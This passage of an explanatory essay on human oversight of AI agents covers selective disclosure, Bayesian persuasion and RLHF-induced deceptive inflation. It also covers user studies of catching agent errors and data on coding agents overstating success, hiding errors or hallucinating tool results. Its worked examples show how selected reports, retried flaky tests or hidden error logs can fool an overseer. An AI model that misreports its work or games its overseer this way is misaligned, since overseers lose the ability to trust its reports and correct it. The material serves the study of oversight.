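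When the sender had drawn only one ball and it was an A, receivers guessed an 82% chance of red on average, which is the correct answer. When the sender had 50 balls to choose from, the average guess after an A fell to 64%, so receivers understood that the A was weaker evidence. But nearly every set of 50 balls includes an A, so if all senders had shown their best ball, the right answer would have been about 50%. Some senders didn't, which made an A slightly more informative than that. Receivers' guesses in this version were about ten percentage points too high on average.

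Receivers fell furthest short of the ideal when senders showed at most three of 50 balls. Given how the senders behaved, an ideal receiver could have reached a correlation of 0.39 between guesses and the true colour, but real receivers reached 0.15. When senders had only three balls and could show them all, the correlations were 0.73 for an ideal receiver and 0.59 for real ones.

Most senders chose the most favourable balls, as Milgrom's theory predicts. A minority, 17% in the version with three balls out of 50, showed their best balls when the urn was red but avoided misleading the receiver when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". An overseer should not assume that an agent is averse to deception unless its training made it so.

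Regulators usually respond to missing information by making disclosure compulsory, but the experiment suggests that this does little against selection. When senders had only as many balls as they could show, they disclosed about two-thirds of them. When they had 10 or 50 balls, they filled 95–100% of the available places, so requiring them to fill every place would have changed almost nothing. A template that requires an agent to report three test results would have the same flaw, because the agent could still choose which results to report. Showing more items helps, but Farina and colleagues note that it could backfire if the limit comes from the receiver's attention. They suggest compressed formats such as nutrition labels, which lose information and still have to be verifiable.

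Other experiments find similar gaps. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders withheld bad news and that many receivers were too trusting when information was missing, unless they got repeated feedback. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had two attributes to disclose. Senders expected receivers to become more suspicious when only one was disclosed, but receivers did not. An agent that reports its tests but says nothing about its permissions may benefit from the same lack of suspicion.

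### An overseer who knows the rule and still loses

Knowing exactly how someone selects the evidence doesn't make the selection harmless. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who must report the full result of an investigation but chooses how to investigate. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor instead designs one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, so a judge who knows the design and reasons correctly still convicts them all, which is 60% of defendants.

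The 100 runs work in the same way. Suppose the overseer approves a run if the risk of a fault is 10% or less. With no report, the risk is 20% and the overseer approves nothing. With a perfect report, the overseer approves the 80 good runs. A designer who wants as many approvals as possible can do better by labelling all 80 good runs "ready" along with *x* of the faulty ones, where

$$\frac{x}{80 + x} = 0.1, \qquad x = \frac{80}{9} \approx 8.9$$

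The rule gives each faulty run the "ready" label with probability 4/9. On average, the overseer approves about 88.9 of every 100 runs, including 8.9 faulty ones, despite knowing the rule. Refusing to trust the label wouldn't help, because a run labeled "ready" does have a 10% chance of being faulty.

The report also doesn't benefit the overseer. A threshold of 10% implies that the loss from approving a faulty run is nine times the gain from approving a good one. The gain from 80 good runs therefore cancels the loss from 8.9 faulty ones, so the overseer would have done equally well by rejecting every run. With a perfect report, the overseer would have kept the whole gain.

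The trick depends on the overseer making a yes-or-no decision. A run with a 10% risk of being faulty gets the same approval as a perfect one, so the designer can mix some faulty runs in with good ones and still get them all approved. If the overseer instead gave each run a score equal to its probability of being good, the designer would gain nothing from mixing. The average score would be 80% under any rule, because a rational person's beliefs have to average out to the starting proportion. Kamenica and Gentzkow likewise note that the prosecutor can benefit only because the judge's action doesn't change in proportion to belief.

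A product team could arrive at something close to the optimal mixture by adjusting the wording of a status message until users approve more runs, without planning to or knowing the theory.

The model also assumes that the overseer sees which rule the designer chose and that the designer can't hide a result after seeing it. Real overseers may lack these protections. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) relaxes the second assumption, letting the designer run further experiments and disclose only some of the outcomes. An agent can do this by rerunning an unreliable test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails. A pass on the first attempt would lower the risk from 20% to 13.6%. If the agent can retry up to five times and report only the pass, and the attempts are independent, a reported pass would lower the risk only to 19.8%.

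### Training on what people see

So far, someone has chosen the selection rule, but training can also produce one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI models. People compare pairs of attempts and say which they prefer, software learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the model towards attempts that should score well. Earlier theory assumed that the people saw everything the model did, though an early experiment had already shown the danger of that assumption. Researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people watching on video sometimes rewarded it for moving between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping.

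In the model of Lang and colleagues, a person sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the attempt that seems better on average under that belief. Let *J* be the true average value of an agent's behaviour and *J*<sub>obs</sub> the average value it appears to have. If *E*⁺ is the average amount by which the person overestimates the work, and *E*⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

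$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

Standard training maximises *J*<sub>obs</sub>. Suppose it settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't. Compared with the truly best behaviour, this behaviour has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> but a lower *J*, so the equation can balance only if its *E*⁺ is higher or its *E*⁻ is lower. This is the core of the main theorem, which Lang and colleagues prove for views that are a fixed function of what happened. They give each case a name.

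*Deceptive inflation* means that the agent's behaviour increases how much the overseer overestimates it on average, and looks better to the overseer than the alternative. Suppose an agent is installing software while a person reads its log. When an installation fails, the agent can let the error appear in the log or discard the error message. A visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden one −6 because nobody knows to fix it, and skipping the installation 0. When the log shows no error, the person thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped the installation. A log with no error therefore seems worth −1.2, which is better than −5, so training rewards the agent for hiding errors. Hiding an error would score worse than showing it only if the person put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

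*Overjustification* means that the agent reduces how much the overseer underestimates its work on average, but does worse work as a result. For example, a successful installation might normally leave no message and be worth 5, while a skipped one is worth 0. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which proves that it succeeded but clutters the log and lowers the value to 4. If an overseer who sees no message thinks success and skipping are equally likely, the expected value is only 2.5, so the agent learns to produce the cluttered log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly hour with an adviser proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

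Overjustification is easy to overlook because the person's beliefs become more accurate. An overseer who treats every silence as a failure protects against hidden errors but encourages overjustification by teaching the agent to spend effort on looking busy. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything, since both compare only how good the work is with how good it looks.

The theorem doesn't show how often these problems occur or how bad they get. Lang and colleagues tested their examples in small simulations with an artificial human, and the agent mostly changed its behaviour at the levels of suspicion the theory predicted. They also found that if the person knew the agent's exact behaviour in advance and reasoned perfectly, *J*<sub>obs</sub> would equal *J* and the incentive to mislead would disappear, but they call this case unrealistic.

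### Can training correct for the view?

If the training software knew what the person believed, it could in principle correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of them, and training that took the person's beliefs into account found it in three. (They put one of the three down to luck.)

More feedback can't fix the remaining failure, because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. People's preferences therefore show only the average value they place on the two cases, and someone who hated hidden errors could give the same feedback as someone who loved them. Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty *ambiguity*, and in some cases it allows the trained agent to do extremely badly by the person's real values.

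*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the correction somewhat more realistic. The earlier model required a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody has in mind. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of a few features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", and assign a value to each. If the software knows that the person believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can attribute their praise to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball.

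Their work also shows that the ambiguity disappears if the beliefs of the person giving feedback about the available observations vary enough to cover all the feature combinations that can really occur. Suppose a manager cares about speed and accuracy, but every report makes the two seem to rise and fall together. The manager's ratings then reveal only the value of speed plus accuracy, and more ratings can't show how much each contributes. One report of work that seems fast but careless would be enough to separate them.

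Nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré also prove that an approximate model is enough if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such models from large AI models, whose internal representations may already contain the features people use. They illustrate this theoretical proposal with small worked examples but did not test it on an actual agent.

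A repair that works for one agent may also fail after the agent adapts to it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) criticises existing methods for mostly testing fixed models, which reveals little about how deception changes as an agent keeps training on the evaluator's feedback. It models the agent and its monitor as players in a game where the monitor must rely on partial evidence because inspection takes resources.

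### Using the theory without its assumptions

Overseers seldom know the selection rule. If the overseer thinks it equally likely that three passes came from a random choice or from the best of ten, the risk is 13.9%, but that figure is only as reliable as the assumed even odds. Counting suspicious omissions may not reveal the rule either. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) considers a receiver who can't tell how much data the sender had or whether any is missing. A nearly optimal strategy for the sender is to claim a better state than the true one and show data that looks typical of the claimed state. Good runs pass 95% of checks, so the most convincing report of a faulty run might contain 19 passes and one failure.

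The starting proportion of faulty runs is often a guess too. Three random passes leave a 1.3% risk of a fault if 5% of runs are faulty, 5.9% if 20% are, and 20% if half are. There may be no record from which to estimate the proportion when a model is new or is doing a new kind of task. Studies of how well people catch an agent's errors don't provide it, because the researchers chose the mix of good and faulty work.

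Checks are rarely independent. If one agent wrote both the code and the tests, a misunderstanding in the code is likely to appear in the tests too. In the extreme case, three checks always pass or fail together, so three passes provide no more evidence than one. Even a random choice then leaves the risk at 13.6% instead of 5.9%. The screeners who doubled up on the Uruzgan video had the same problem.

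Most of this theory also assumes that the sender can't make things up. If the agent would write "three checks passed" whatever happened, that report is equally likely after a good run and a faulty one, so the risk stays at 20%. An overseer who can rerun even one check, chosen at random, will learn more from a pass than from three genuine passes the agent picked out of ten.

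## Do people catch an agent's errors from step lists, summaries and passing tests?

Most overseers of AI agents are busy, imperfect reasoners with a few minutes to spare. Several studies from 2026 measured how many of an agent's errors such people catch. In most of these studies, they could also open the full trace, run the code or search the web, so they could often have found the errors they missed.

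### Long lists of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies that used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system. Its agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. The screen shows the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser. All participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

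In the first study, 12 people each ran three tasks at once, since people often leave an agent working while they do something else. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Finished attempts | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
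| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the user had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The user read in the log that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The aquarium task failed mostly because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents have their own prices. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

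These numbers depend on both the user and the agent, so they don't measure only how well people spot errors. Someone who noticed the guessed price but couldn't get the agent to fix it still counted as a failure. Some users also noticed problems but accepted them. One saw that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. Another saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but trusted it anyway.

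Nine of the 12 complained that the text, plans and screenshots were too long or repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something in it seemed wrong. This is efficient, but it can miss errors such as a guessed ticket price, which looks much like a real one.

### Why a sensible process is weak evidence

The second study tested three shorter views of finished tasks, again with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first. One view was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. Another was a short text justifying the answer, with citations linking to screenshots. The last was a list of requirements for a correct answer, along with the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was always available too. Participants said whether the agent's answer was correct, or that they had too little information to tell.

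| View | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. But a reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right. For the aquarium task, a sensible agent would look up the daily and pass prices and subtract. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or made it up, so it should hardly change the overseer's mind.

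Flowcharts can still reveal a missing step, but they don't show when the agent carried out a step badly. One task asked for Yellowstone hikes recommended by at least three people with children, and a participant caught the error by noticing that the agent never checked whether the reviewers had children.

The presence of evidence reassured people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because they saw the kind of information they would have relied on themselves. Others opened only some of the screenshots supporting a claim.

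The ranking of the three views is less certain than it looks in the table. Each view was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. The scoring also favoured citations. Each view included two wrong answers, and "insufficient information" counted as a correct response to both in the citations view but to only one in each of the other views. Even if the tasks were equally hard, a gap as large as the one between 9 and 15 catches would occur by chance about one time in seven.

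The list of requirements may also have helped by making people do more work. They took longest with it and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some found the list confusing because it presented facts out of context, and that confusion may have led them to check the trace. Others valued it for showing what the agent had failed to find.

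### Check marks and misplaced confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that combined the best parts of the three views. It kept the full trace and added a short summary, the assumptions, and a list of requirements. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking on an item took the user to the relevant text and screenshot.

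Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers rotated the tasks between displays, which removed the main flaw of the second study.

Accuracy barely changed, with people judging 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary display (73%) and 37 of 48 with the new one (77%). They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came from accepting two more right answers. Catching an error took them an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one.

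Their confidence changed more, as these averages on a seven-point scale show:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, caught | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Right answer, accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 |

With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so someone who rechecked answers when unsure would have rechecked wrong answers more often than right ones. This difference in confidence disappeared with the new display.

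The check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers filled them in by hand and followed the agent's trace even when it was wrong, so a requirement that the agent falsely claimed to have met got a green check mark. The mark only repeated the agent's claim, but it looked like the result of an inspection. One participant complained that a check mark seemed "100% confident". If the theatre's manager used this display, "duplicates merged" would get a check mark because the agent believed the two Martins were duplicates.

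The study can't isolate the effect of the check marks, because the new display also added links, highlights and a summary. The increase in confidence is uncertain too. It is based on 11 missed errors with each display, and the 95% interval for the standardised effect runs from about 0 to 1.88. For accuracy, the interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have improved accuracy quite a lot or reduced it somewhat.

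Participants often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Omissions were especially hard to spot. In one task, the agent was asked which of Apple's directors had not held a top executive post when they joined the board. It named one person, but the correct answer had three. Checking that one name would not reveal an error. One participant said they could check certain facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

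*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found something similar when people watched agents operate websites with manipulative designs, such as defaults that favour the seller. These observers, who like drone screeners did not control what they saw, concentrated on interpreting the agent's actions and tended to miss manipulation outside its immediate path.

### Four views of the same request

A larger study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each person used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, which were comparable across displays. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

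In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. Nobody can see the problem from this request alone, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless.

The table gives the results for each display. The values of *d′* (sensitivity) follow from the approval rates.

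| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | *d′* | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33 s |

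People refused more legitimate requests as the displays became fuller, so some of the improvement came from being more willing to object. But *d′* also rose, which means they got better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last display connected existing facts without adding new ones, in a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and left the judgement to the reader. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so its advantage is uncertain. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two displays.

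Participants' confidence also tracked their accuracy better as the displays became fuller, unlike in the last Magentic-UI study. A plausible reason is that the statements in Hossain and colleagues' display were accurate and came from a separate record of events, while the check marks in Magentic-UI repeated the agent's mistakes. The tasks and participants also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

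Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests when half of all requests were unsafe. Unsafe requests are probably much rarer in ordinary use, and people who have approved many harmless ones in a row may look less carefully at the next. The volunteers were unpaid, only 20 used each display, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

### When all the tests pass

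A passing test is one of the most convincing things an agent can show a programmer. *Looks Fine to Me* tested how far passing tests mislead people. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

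Given that mix of tasks, passing the checks the first time rules out visible failures but not silent defects, so it raises the chance that the code is correct from one in three to one in two. Participants didn't know the mix, but they treated a pass as much stronger evidence than that. Of the 71 tasks with a silent defect and a recorded outcome, they fixed the defect in 28. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

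The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Looked into a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(The other two fixes came from people who skipped some of these stages, for example by spotting the problem in the code.)

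Almost everyone checked the code in some way, and the most common failure was in how they checked it. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its own work without saying what to look for. In one task, the code was supposed to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, while rerunning the supplied example would not.

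People recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had evidence that revealed it. This suggests that getting the evidence was harder than interpreting it, although the people who thought of a good test were probably also better at interpreting the result.

The catch rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people found the refund problem, but only one of 12 noticed code that merged two gym classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Average confidence was 4.50 on the first task and 4.08 on the second, so it barely reflected this difference. The overall catch rate of 39% therefore depends as much on the six defects the researchers chose as on the people looking for them.

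### Reading the tests instead of the code

One response to these problems is to have people review the tests instead of the code, since tests are shorter. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Participants saw a correct program with an AI-written assertion and judged whether the assertion was right.

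Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. If catching an incorrect assertion counts as a hit, their *d′* was about 0.6, and they leaned towards accepting assertions. In the most extreme case, a program that listed the items two lists had in common, 92% recognised the correct assertion but only 10% recognised the incorrect one as wrong.

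Plain-English explanations did not help overall. Some were incomplete because they left out a condition in the assertion. With these, people judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% with no explanation, though that comparison is only descriptive. It is clearer that incomplete explanations led to lower accuracy than exact ones. Incomplete explanations also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation, so readers apparently overestimated how well they understood the code.

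These programs were short, and the assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A newer model would presumably write fewer incorrect assertions, but that wouldn't make the remaining ones easier to see.

### Does a visible failure keep people alert?

A failed check gives people an obvious reason to look closely. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said that seeing a failure also made them more suspicious of later work. When a task with a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. A test comparing participants rather than single tasks gave a p-value of 0.046.

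This doesn't establish that one success makes people less watchful again, because the group with a task in between had only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, people should also have returned to their usual catch rate of about 39%, or roughly four of the 11. They caught only one, so bad luck or some other difference between the groups probably contributed. Overall, participants caught about as many silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

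The effect of feedback may have lasted longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and their catch rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second half. They did extra checking as often as before, but chose better checks and understood the results better. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Their confidence when they missed a defect fell only slightly, from 4.12 to 3.94.

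### What developers look at when they work

In experiments, people have to judge each piece of work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) instead interviewed 17 developers about what they do in their own jobs. All of them used agents at least weekly, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews were in July and August 2025, when the participants mostly gave agents fairly small tasks.

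Much of their oversight happened before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it went. They did most of their checking at the end, using the changed code, the test results and the agent's summary.

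Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts in this final review.

- *Reading the plan instead of the work.* One developer looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what the agent did in between. This assumes that agents follow their plans. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a study of 5,851 real coding sessions, agents skipped about 28% of the steps they had announced.
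- *Treating passing tests as proof.* Several developers preferred reading test results to reading code. Some recognised that this works only if the tests are good, and one thought that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests.
- *Eyeballing.* Developers skimmed file names, the names of functions, or the agent's summary for anything odd. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent's final report mentioned only about one action in eleven.
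- *Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory.* One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer if they agreed. This check helps only if the agents make different mistakes, unlike the screeners who all watched one video.

Interviews can show that people use these shortcuts but not how often the shortcuts fail. For example, an agent that skips steps in its plan isn't necessarily at fault. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' departures from their plans did not predict whether developers later changed or removed the agents' code.

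Developers may also check the finished code carefully but pay little attention to the actions that produced it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions this way. Heavy users of agents may hear about more incidents and face more requests, so this doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless.

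### The view, and everything else

Hossain and colleagues' study is the best evidence here that the view matters, because people with different displays faced the same kinds of decision. In *Looks Fine to Me*, everyone had the same screen and full access to the code, so a narrow view can't explain why some people caught a defect that others missed. But in 36 of the 71 tasks, nobody ran a test that could have revealed the defect. What overseers see depends partly on their own effort and skill.

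People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Fixing a defect takes time in itself, so five more minutes would not necessarily have led people to fix the others. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, nobody had to fix anything, but people still took longer on average when they spotted an incorrect assertion (123 seconds) than when they wrongly accepted one (97 seconds).

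When agents produce a lot of work, people can't read all of it carefully, however hard they try. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after the developer adopted agents. Someone who spent a whole 40-hour week reading those changes would have to get through 250 to 500 lines an hour. No display can make that much careful reading practical, though a good one can help people choose what to read.

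The evidence on skill is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is what one would expect. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, and neither did programming experience in the study by Kaufman and colleagues. Writing a test for refunds may take a different skill from spotting a flaw in a line of logic.

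None of these experiments varied the stakes, although people say that stakes affect how carefully they check. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt unimportant and so didn't deserve much effort. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who read and approved every line of serious production code and another who let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. People may therefore catch more errors in work they care about than they do in the laboratory. They may also catch fewer in everyday work, because participants in an experiment know they are being tested and have nothing else to do.

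*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives rough evidence from real scientific work, where the results matter. It followed a person working with several AI agents on three X-ray experiments. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The other errors did not necessarily survive, because the agents also corrected themselves and each other, often by reading code and logs. In one case the person noticed that the measurement positions were 0.05 mm apart, although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm, and this led one of the agents to find and fix the software fault.

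## What changes when the watched system writes the account or frames the question?

In most of those studies, researchers designed the view, but in everyday use the agent supplies much of it. The agent writes the final report and often decides when to ask a person a question and how to word it.

### A car that asks for help

When a driverless taxi's software is unsure about something on the road, it sends a question to a remote helper, who can look at live video from the car's outside cameras. The helper answers, and the software decides what to do next.

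Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* summarises Missy Cummings' comparison of drone operators with the remote helpers who assist robotaxis. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies automation at George Mason University, sat with drone operators as a doctoral student. She thinks robotaxi companies are repeating mistakes the military made with early drones, including slow connections, confusing controls, and work that swings between boredom and overload. In one incident, a Waymo helper told a car to turn left at a traffic light that looked yellow on the helper's screen but had already turned red.

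The helper read the picture correctly, but the picture was old. Suppose a light stays yellow for four seconds, and the helper's answer reaches the car two seconds after the frame is captured. Half of the answers based on a yellow light will then arrive after the light has turned red.

A case in Austin, Texas, shows how the question itself can matter. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport safety board, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without a crash.

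The NTSB's account doesn't cover what was on the helper's screen, so the wrong answer could have come from a poor picture, a hasty look or the wording of the question. Four human drivers had already passed the bus when the helper answered, which may have made it look as if the signals were off.

The question was also badly worded. It combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its lights were on, so "no" would be correct both for a school bus with its lights off and for an ordinary coach. Someone who couldn't make out the lights would also be tempted to answer "no". The question was about the bus rather than whether to drive past it. A wrong "yes" would have delayed the car by a few seconds, while a wrong "no" could have killed a child, but a helper who is only naming what is in a picture has little reason to lean towards caution. "Is it safe to drive past?" would have made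 the stakes obvious.

If a car requests help only when its software is uncertain, helpers cannot correct its confident mistakes. Waymo had blamed software for earlier incidents in which its cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then kept going. It updated the software on 17 November 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator opened a new inquiry into those vehicles a year later. Most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Better software might not have prevented the one in Austin, where the car stopped correctly and made its mistake after a person answered its request.

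Asking about everything creates a different problem, because the system may have to wait for answers. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes a power cut in San Francisco that left Waymo cars blocking the streets while they waited for their remote operators.

AI agents that ask for permission face the same choices. The theatre's agent could ask "May I merge 214 duplicates?", and the manager would probably say yes, even though the question wrongly assumes that all the records are duplicates, which is the mistake the manager is supposed to catch. If the agent asked "Are these two J. Martins the same person?", the manager might remember the mother and daughter.

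### How often do agents misreport their work?

The best figure from ordinary work comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They drew 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they supported. The researchers found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

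The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies. The rate could also be too low for these reports, because the researchers counted only claims they could show to be unfaithful and left some others unresolved.

Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that the agent withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. Some claims had more than one fault, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

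| Fault | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when 225 tests had passed but the change had gone to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A count of 14 pending tasks, when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio, presented as the established cause |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", when the healthy version was the old one |

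Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. In most cases the agent had done real work but claimed more than that work supported. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) fits this pattern. Its coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps for which the author's software could read their commands. An overseer who asks only whether the agent ran the tests will therefore miss most of the problem.

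Some agents invent work, particularly when they lack a tool they need. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety documents that developers publish with new models). It reports that when prompts called for an ability the model lacked, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated 74% of the time and the later Mythos Preview 15%. Earlier models often wrote out both a command and a made-up result, as if a database had replied.

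OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar test. The model gets a task that normally needs a web search, but the search tool doesn't work, and OpenAI checks whether the model admits this in its final message. Because the researchers broke the tool themselves, they know what an honest report has to include. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

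These tests provoke failures, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI also reran 54,218 of its staff's past coding requests with each model in a simulated workspace. A monitoring model flagged lower-severity problems in 13.6% of Astra's attempts and 19.5% of Sol's. These problems are most often things like overstated confidence or success.

### Mistakes, omissions, spin and deceit

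A false or misleading report harms the overseer whatever its cause, but the cause affects what to do next. Showing that an agent deceived someone also takes more evidence than showing that it made a mistake.

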